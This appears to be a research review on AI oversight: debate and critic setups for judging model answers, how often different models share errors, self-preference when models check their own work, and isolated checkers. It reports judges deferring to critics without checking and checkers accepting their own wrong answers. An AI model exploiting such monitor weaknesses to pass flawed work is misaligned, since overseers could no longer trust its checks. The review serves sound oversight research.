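Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of these puzzles itself, but with a critic's help it rejected nearly four in five wrong solutions and almost no correct ones. The Opus judge still accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions it saw.

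A commenter on the June update objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject answers in more equal numbers, so debate could score higher even if its verdicts were no better. The researchers replied with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which a judge can't improve just by rejecting more often at random. Balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points in the same three pairings, so a more even split of verdicts doesn't explain the result.

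In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions in an earlier version of the experiment. Participants in that version chose their own positions, and judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both sides were wrong. The researchers later found that the poor results were partly due to the tests in one of their code benchmarks. Automated review flagged 57% of its tasks for problems such as vague instructions or tests that rejected valid programs. The researchers got the positive results after replacing the faulty benchmarks and changing the format, which makes a repetition by another group especially useful.

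### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of deferring to it.

The first condition compares two models on the same job, which is different from asking whether checking is easier than solving. In all five original pairings, the larger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. But gpt-oss-120B classified solutions slightly less well than its smaller judge did unaided, and the smaller Qwen critic beat its judge by only 0.7 points, so neither critic could help its judge much.

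A further experiment supports this explanation. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model cut debate's lead over consultancy on code from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much higher without a critic and about the same with one. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also cut the lead, to 7.3 points, again by raising its score without a critic. Some of the 14-point lead therefore came from the original judge performing below its ability.

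For the second condition, Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts and recorded whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing a program or deriving a rule. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the successful pairings had done their own checking 91–100% of the time after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time when only the generator argued, but 31% of the time when a critic joined in. For the small Qwen judge, the rate fell from 67% to 53%.

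One task asked for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the sample inputs again and accepted the program. After the critic argued from the correct minimum, the judge made up its own case, with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5.

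In the other example, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported the program's output. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Other figures cast doubt on how much the judges' checking contributed. In the June update, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall on code, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Hard problems probably explain part of this drop, since they mislead both models. But Elasky and colleagues suspect the judge was mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, despite instructions to verify the solution itself.

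The error rates support this. In the three successful pairings, the critics' verdicts were wrong on about 11%, 9% and 22% of solutions, and the judges' verdicts after a full debate were wrong on about 12%, 8% and 19%. A pipeline that dropped the judge and used the critic's verdicts would have performed about as well. The judge was more useful with gpt-oss on code, where the critic was wrong 20% of the time and the judge 17%.

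Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and they can't separate the two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The successful pairings also included the most capable models. The first condition has better support, since changing the judge had the predicted effect. It is also easy to test before deployment by comparing the critic's verdicts with those of the judge working alone on a few hundred answers already known to be right or wrong.

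### Judging factual claims

None of these tasks involved false statements about the world. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft, another copy argued for a false one, and the judge had to pick the true one. One debater therefore always had to defend a falsehood, unlike a critic that is free to agree.

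Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They started below chance because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. Hearing a single advocate didn't help them. When people were at least 75% confident after a debate or group discussion, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A pipeline could therefore send less confident verdicts for further checks.

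Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what random guessing would score. Hearing stronger models argue can therefore make a weak judge abandon correct answers, at least when one of those models has to argue for the wrong side.

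### One critique is usually enough

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening barely changed the judge's verdicts. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of solutions. Before these speeches, the judge had already seen the solution, the critic's verdict and its main evidence. Neither side could change its position, so the speeches mostly defended positions already taken. In two of the published transcripts, the generator correctly pointed out that the critic had misread its work, but the critic repeated the mistake.

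Adding a second generator, which solved the problem separately and argued for its own solution, did not help the judges as a critic did. It made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's.

A single critique costs much less than a full debate. Excluding the cost of writing the solution, checking one programming problem with the larger Qwen pair cost about 1.6 cents with the judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. For one logic puzzle with the Gemini models, the costs were about 6, 13 and 49 cents. A single critique was also cheaper than having the generator defend its own work. A developer with money left after one critique would probably gain more from a stronger critic than from more rounds.

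These results apply to checking finished answers. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the debates, and rebuttals might still be useful for training.

### Errors that critics find and errors they miss

When critics in the Elasky study accepted a wrong solution, they had adopted the generator's view of the problem in 85–100% of cases, according to reviews of the transcripts. On a logic puzzle, for instance, a critic might confirm that the grid followed the generator's rule without testing that rule against the examples. Judges made the same mistake on the puzzles, and on code they often reran only the test cases that the generator or critic had supplied. In both situations, the text they read lacked the check that would have exposed the error.

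Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how hard it is to notice something missing. They took step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about scenes in pictures and short texts, and planted one of three errors in them. An omission removed an important premise or step, a contradiction made the explanation conflict with itself, and a hallucination added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. They then asked 800 people and six AI models whether each explanation contained an error.

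| Planted error | Detected by people | Detected by models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. Across all the explanations, they reported errors in 50% of those with cautious wording and 41% of those with confident wording.

Omissions are harder to find than contradictions or added details because the checker has to work out what the explanation should have contained. Repeating the check doesn't solve this. When a model examined the same explanations five times, it found hallucinations in 95.6% of its attempts and omissions in 28.4%, and it never found 58% of the omissions. Omissions were also the most common fault in explanations that the models wrote themselves.

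The high detection rate for hallucinations comes from checkers that could see both the picture and the text. It is weak evidence of how well checkers would catch invented references such as Harland and Voss, which a checker without a catalogue would have to judge from memory.

The checker found far more omissions when its prompt told it what to look for. With a general question about errors, the model found 31% of omissions. With a prompt that described the three types of error, it found 79%, and its false rejection rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false rejection rate rose to 50%. If 200 of 1,000 explanations had an omission and the rest were sound, the model would find 22 more omissions with the third prompt than with the second, but it would also wrongly reject 240 more sound explanations.

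## How often models make the same mistakes

Critics in the Elasky study usually missed an error because they had adopted the generator's view of the problem. Two models can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's work. A second model therefore helps most when it fails on different items from the first.

### The probability that two models both fail

Suppose one model fails on a share *p*₁ of items and another on a share *p*₂. If the failures are independent, both models fail on *p*₁*p*₂ of the items. The general formula adds a term for error correlation:

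P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the two models' failures, with each item counted as 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. φ is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to two checkers that accept the same false claim. The checker in the first section accepted 40% of false claims, or 80 out of 200. If a second checker with the same error rate reviews the same 200 claims, the number that get past both depends on φ:

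| φ | Share of false claims that both accept | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 32 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 44 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 75 |
| 1 | 40% | 80 |

If the two checkers fail independently, the second catches 48 of the 80 false claims that the first accepted, but it catches only five if their failures are correlated with a φ of 0.9.

How many false claims get past two checkers depends on how often they make the same mistakes, as well as on how accurate each one is. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both. If the first checker also accepts every false claim the second one accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

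### Two copies of one model

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured this overlap on 18,000 short retail and finance tasks, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy and checking a transaction against a limit. One agent did its part and handed the work to a second. An ordinary program, not a language model, decided whether each agent had followed the rules. The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting any results.

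The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second agent was another copy of Mistral Small 24B in a third of the missions, the same company's smaller Ministral 8B in another third, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

| Second agent | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 0.92 |
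| Ministral 8B | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 |

Two copies of one model had a φ of 0.916, and putting that value into the formula gives the measured 36.3%. In 90% of the missions where at least one copy failed, both failed.

φ can't reach 1 when two models have different failure rates, because they can't fail on exactly the same items. At Ministral's failure rate, the highest possible φ is about 0.79, so Gemma's higher φ doesn't show that it shares more failures with Mistral Small than Ministral does. The odds ratio, which avoids this problem, compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first agent has failed with its odds when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 784 for two copies, 131 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma. Changing the model reduced the association significantly, but also changing the company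 made no significant further difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but all five of their measures showed a much stronger association for the two copies. The result for companies is weaker because it compares only one Ministral model with one Gemma model.

A handoff can itself cause joint failures, because the second agent may fail when it receives bad work. The researchers therefore also ran smaller tests in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. The pattern was the same, and in one test both copies failed in 83% of the missions where at least one did.

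In these failures, both agents were doing the task rather than checking each other's work. An agent that would miscalculate a refund might still notice someone else's miscalculation, so the 90% does not estimate how many errors a critic misses. The figure is most relevant when the critic has to redo the task, such as when it can only check a claim against its own memory. A similar problem arises when one model writes both a program and its tests.

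Asking the same model again has little effect on errors of this kind. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions that asked for rough numerical estimates. It split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the random scatter around that average. The scatter in one agent's answers was unrelated to the scatter in another's, so the agents were independent in that sense. But two attempts by the same model scattered around the same wrong number, so their errors had a correlation of 0.91 across all the questions. Averaging the answers of thirty agents reduced the error of a single agent by only 1.7%.

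### Models from different companies

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a lower correlation, 0.59, between two attempts by different models, but this is still far from independence. Studies of other tasks also find that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 350 models. It looked at questions that two models had both answered incorrectly and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

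When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were both more accurate. On the first leaderboard, accuracy mattered most. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often, while sharing a company added 2. On the second leaderboard, sharing an architecture added about 8 points, sharing a company 7, and the same difference in accuracy 5.

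Comparison with random choice can make models look more alike than they are. If a question has one tempting wrong option and two absurd ones, even models with nothing in common will tend to choose the tempting one. Some of the excess over 33% therefore comes from the questions, which makes the 60% weak evidence that the models share a flaw. This hardly matters for a pipeline, since the checker accepts the wrong answer either way.

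The models are also old, and all of the leaderboard questions were multiple choice. Wrong answers are more likely to match when there are few to choose from, and lucky guesses can hide failures. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the options. At least one model got each question right when the options were given, but there were 10 questions that no model got right without them. Language models graded the free answers, so some of those failures may be grading errors.

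Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so the similarity score removes chance agreement:

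similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Average similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections that Goel and colleagues used, and in every subject of the larger one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the questions were again multiple choice.

More recent measurements compare pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. Chen used 15 models current in mid-2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models and true-or-false claims, which are closer to the statements in a hallucinated text. Their figures in this table come from two kinds of probe. A probe is a simple classifier that derives a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

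| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Using a model from a different family lowers the correlation between errors each time, but most of it remains. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the drop barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim.

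The test most similar to checking a claim against a source comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average φ between two models was 0.39, which made the nine worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors match the view of a minority of people.

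Models also share errors on plain factual questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. A pipeline that treated their agreement as confirmation would have accepted all 172 wrong answers.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models in a larger group fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of the problems. However, the best model scored only 84% on this well-known test, which is low for systems of this strength, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers.

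Forecasting errors also correlate strongly between models from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical for human forecasters. All three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen.

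Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro defines error, as the forecast minus the outcome, because the outcome is the same for all three models. If three forecasters each said about 50% on every question, with small independent variations, their errors would correlate almost perfectly even though they shared no bias. The 0.77 correlation shows that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of the error, but it is much weaker evidence that the models reason alike.

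### How shared mistakes inflate a judge's scores

When a judge has no answer key, it may work out its own answer and compare the two. It then accepts any wrong answer that matches its own and rejects any right answer that doesn't.

Suppose a generator is right on 60 of 100 questions and the judge on 80. They are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. The judge wrongly rejects the generator's answers to the five questions that only the generator got right. If the two models give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15 questions they both miss, the judge also accepts five wrong answers. These errors cancel out, so the generator's measured score equals its true score of 60%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 15 questions, the judge accepts nine wrong answers and the measured score rises to 64%. The false acceptance rate rises from 12.5% to 22.5%, although neither model has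 become less accurate.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when judges accepted or rejected free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. This is a correlation, and testing whether similarity causes the higher scores would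 require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

The most recent evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The study compared how ordinary language models and two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, grade work against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The decision models give a probability for each permitted grade and write no explanation. This difference in design might have led the two kinds of model to make different mistakes.

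AI judges mostly repeated the most confident errors made by Jev and the Decider. The test of Jev used the grades on which it was most confident and disagreed with the human label, 12 from each of seven test sets, 84 in all. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash graded the same items, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's error. If the errors were independent, the expected figure would be 50.3%, after allowing for how often each judge gives that wrong grade to similar work. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

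These cases are extreme because of how they were selected. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess above the expected rate was 19 to 34 percentage points on six test sets and 9 on the seventh. Many of the "errors" are also debatable. Several people had graded 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. But Jev's errors were most widely shared where it was most confident, and a pipeline that sends only uncertain verdicts to a second judge would not send those on.

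### Why models fail on the same items

Some questions are hard for all models, and that alone can produce a sizeable correlation between their errors. For example, suppose two unrelated models each fail on 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, each model fails 40% of the time. If their failures were independent across the whole test, both would fail on 16% of the questions. Instead, both fail on 1% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall. That gives a φ of about 0.38, close to the correlations between model families in Kohli's and Chen's studies.

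Kohli tested how far item difficulty could explain the nine-model panel's poor performance. He simulated votes that were independent except that each model had its own error rates on easy, medium and hard items. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent voters. With ten difficulty levels instead of three, it accounted for 13% to 34%, depending on the test. The simulation may underestimate the role of difficulty because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which misses items that people find easy and models find hard. Goel and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how many models got a question right, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

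Mislabelled questions can have the same effect, especially with accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 questions, and two excellent models answer all 20 correctly, so both are marked wrong on them. If each model also makes 20 real mistakes, independently of the other, the measured φ is about 0.49, almost all of it due to the faulty key. This could partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked for label errors in their estimation questions and flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so label errors were not the main cause there. This result may not apply to the multiple-choice tests, where a wrong key marks a correct answer as completely wrong.

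The most common explanation for models making the same mistakes is shared training data, which is plausible because developers use much of the same internet text. Spiro also lists similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but doesn't separate the three. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This tendency accounted for about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors from question to question. They don't know what causes it, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

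The evidence is better for the later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 with Llama 3.1 8B before and after this stage, and the similarity of their mistakes rose from 0.04 to 0.17. With a Mistral model, it rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Similar instruction data may explain the increase, but the study did not compare the datasets. Across the larger set of models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among those with instruction training.

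The same comparison included a version of Falcon built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use. After instruction training, its mistakes were more like those of the Falcon transformer (a similarity of 0.11) than those of Llama or Mistral (about 0.06). Sharing a developer seems to have mattered more than sharing an architecture. Architecture may still matter, because the Mamba version was less similar to Llama and Mistral than the Falcon transformer was, but one model is too few to tell.

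Models can also learn errors from each other, because developers often train a new model on text or labels that an existing model produced. One of the judges that repeated the Decider's errors comes from the same series as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Decider's published training code uses to label artificial examples. Perplexity has not disclosed how many of the 626,033 training examples were of this kind. Kim and colleagues found an even closer match between Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Neither case proves imitation, and none of these studies tested it by training otherwise identical models with and without another model's output.

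### Looking for shared errors without an answer key

Developers usually can't calculate φ for their own material, because it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. They ask two checkers to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, and developers can detect this without knowing which claim is true.

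The method finds only contradictions. If both checkers treat a made-up 2019 article by Harland and Voss as real, they will accept the claim that it exists and reject the claim that it doesn't. These verdicts are consistent, so the method can't distinguish them from correct ones. In tests on models' written answers, with a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the test. Its count of shared errors is therefore a minimum, and a low count doesn't show that two checkers are independent.

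In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) look for signs of shared mistakes in ordinary conversation instead. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. Texts that share patterns compress better together. After adjusting for length and for how often each character appeared, they compared the results with the models' wrong answers on ten other tests.

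Pairs of models whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, even when their accuracy was similar and their answers had similar meanings. The average correlation was only −0.22, too weak to predict how any particular pair will perform. A developer could compare models' writing to choose which pairs to test first, but would still need a set of answers with known errors to measure how often both models fail.

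## Whether a different or isolated checker catches more

A checker from another model family and an isolated checker are both meant to avoid repeating the generator's mistakes.

### Checkers from the same family and from other families

Lu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 37 open models and nine sets of questions. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The questions included Sudoku, matrix multiplication, school mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science, so the errors were wrong answers rather than invented facts.

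Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more of the problems gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker models did. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

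The likely reason is that a wrong answer looks right to a model that would have written something similar. Across 12 of the models, the closer two models' written solutions were in meaning, the more wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the two came from different families. Family is only a rough guide to this similarity. The study also counts Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so it doesn't show how much a developer gains by using a checker from another company.

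Some of the advantage of checking across families may come from the generators. A checker with fixed error rates gains more from a weak generator, as the worked example in the first section showed, and a strong model that checks other families is often checking answers from weaker models. False acceptance rates avoid this problem because they count only wrong answers. But they can still depend on the generator, because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions and may be harder for any checker to spot.

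The strongest reasoning models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Lu and colleagues suspected that these models already check themselves while solving, so they searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already reconsidered its answer has probably fixed the mistakes it can recognise, leaving those it can't for a second check. The phrases are indirect evidence, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything. But a comparison of Qwen models before and after reasoning training also supports this explanation. After training, they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checks, while becoming better at checking other families'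 answers.

Gains also varied by type of question. They were highest for Sudoku, logic and mathematics, where checking is easier than solving, and lowest for questions that depend on recalling facts. A checker from another family, working from memory, would catch the invented article by Harland and Voss only if it could recall the research on shift work better than the generator could, or at least rated the citation as doubtful.

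### Strong models marking each other's proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on much harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded, wrote step-by-step solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, most of which asked for open-ended answers such as proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked proper support.

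The three models then marked the same steps. Gemini missed more errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also missed the most errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini probably missed them because they were harder to see, not because it favoured its own work. GPT-5 and Gemini both found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers.

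Gemini showed a clearer sign of favoring its own work when it checked correct steps. It wrongly rejected about 7% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 15% of those in GPT-5's. A checker from another model family may therefore reject more good work because the reasoning is unfamiliar.

The checker's ability mattered much more than whose work it was checking. The published scores imply that Gemini accepted about 21% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, GPT-4.1 about 86%, and Llama 3.3 70B about 90%. Using Llama instead of Gemini to check Gemini's work would bring in a different model family but lose most of the error detection.

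Weak checkers often passed claims that a solution hadn't fully justified. In one solution, Gemini stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The human markers objected to this step, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it.

A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the same model, gpt-oss-20B, was hardly better than a single check. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 on a scale that rewards both accepting correct steps and rejecting wrong ones.

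### Models that accept their own errors

An experiment testing whether models favour their own errors has to account for how convincing each generator's errors are. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models were given medical images from five datasets and answered questions such as which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on.

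Each model first checked its own answers in a fresh session, where it saw the image, the question and the proposed answer. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. They also accepted about 81% of the right ones, so their approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. If 412 of 1,000 answers were right, which was roughly the models' accuracy in a later experiment, this check would accept 335 right answers and 417 wrong ones. About 45% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 41% of all answers.

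Every model then judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. A statistical model fitted to the 122,364 judgments adjusted for some checkers accepting more answers overall and some generators making more convincing mistakes. After these adjustments, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the checker had written it.

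Because these ratios compare odds rather than probabilities, a checker that accepts 60% of comparable errors from other models would accept about 78% of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 93% at 8.53. The ratios support using a different model more strongly than a plain comparison of gains does, because they separate whether the checker made the error from how hard the error is to spot.

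A model might accept its own answers more readily whether they are right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models accepted their own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers, and their own wrong answers about 18 points more often than other models' wrong answers. A general preference for their own answers therefore explains a good part of the effect. The extra 7 or so points for wrong answers came largely from one model, Gemma 4, and three of the six models showed no sign of this extra effect.

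The 71.0% figure needs testing before it is applied to other tasks. The models are small, and in a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A checker that is the same model as the generator can still be given different information. The simplest way is to open a new session, so that the checker reads the finished answer but not the conversation that led to it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) compared this with reviewing in the original session and concluded that seeing the earlier conversation biases the review. A second review in the original session lowered the share of reported faults that were real from 26.2% to 21.0%. The second review seems to have added complaints instead of reconsidering the earlier ones.

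A checker in a new session still sees the answer, which can be enough to sway it. Jin and colleagues gave the Phi-4 model 255 pairs of answers, each pair containing two different answers to the same question, and presented each answer in turn as the proposed one. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 73% of the pairs. When the two answers were an explicit yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases.

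*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early method for hiding the answer during part of the check. One model does all the work:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and plans questions that would expose mistakes in it.
3. It answers those questions and compares the results with the draft.
4. It writes a final version that takes account of any inconsistencies.

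The paper compares several versions of the third step. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in one prompt that includes the draft, so it can easily copy its own mistake. The two-step version answers the questions in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, and it gives each question its own prompt so that the answers can't influence each other.

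The wording of the questions also matters. "Did Harland and Voss publish a study of nurses' sleep in 2019?" reveals the claim, and a model may agree with it. If the question is instead "Which 2019 study compared the sleep of nurses on day and night shifts?", a model that invented the reference is less likely to produce the same two names again.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of check with ordinary self-review, in which the model sees its full answer. Eight open models checked their own answers to questions in mathematics, science and common sense. With the newer method, the model answered up to five verification questions without seeing its draft, then judged the draft against those answers.

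| Model | Wrong answers caught, ordinary review → hidden draft | False rejection, ordinary review → hidden draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% → 54% | 57% → 24% |
| Llama 8B | 59% → 76% | 23% → 32% |
| Llama 70B | 42% → 43% | 9% → 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 15% → 35% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% → 52% | 3% → 10% |
| Qwen 32B | 43% → 46% | 5% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 85% → 79% | 11% → 9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% → 85% | 8% → 4% |
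| All models | 55% → 59% | 11% → 11% |

The overall improvement was small, from 55% to 59% of wrong answers caught, but results varied widely by model. Qwen 14B, which had accepted nearly everything it wrote, caught more than twice as many errors. The two gpt-oss models, already the best checkers, caught slightly fewer but also rejected fewer correct answers. Hiding the draft seems to help most when a model accepts too many of its own wrong answers. It also uses many tokens. In the full correction system, gpt-oss-120B used about 10,000 tokens per problem on verification, compared with about 500 for a typical first answer.

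### Training a model with an isolated checker

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, applied isolation to invented and distorted facts. Their method trains a model to answer from supplied documents, using copies of the same model in three roles:

1. The solver reads a question and the documents and writes an answer.
2. The proposer splits the answer into claims and turns each into a question with a claimed answer. "Sales rose to 40 million in 2023" might become "What were sales in 2023?" and "40 million".
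3. The checker receives the questions and the documents, but neither the draft nor the claimed answers. It answers each question several times, and the program keeps the most common result.
4. The program compares the two sets of answers. If any pair differs, the whole response gets a penalty of −1, and if they all match, it gets 0.

Training then adjusts the model to avoid the penalty. It needs no human labels because the checker's answers replace them. The researchers focused on numbers, which models often misquote and a program can easily compare.

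Before training, a separate judge model found 55.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses consistent with their sources on two hallucination tests. After training, the figure was about 75%. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a long document supports the response, the score rose from 57.1% to 85.2% with biomedical training data and to 80.1% with general data. Li and colleagues picked the version of the model that scored best on their evaluation tests, which probably inflates these results.

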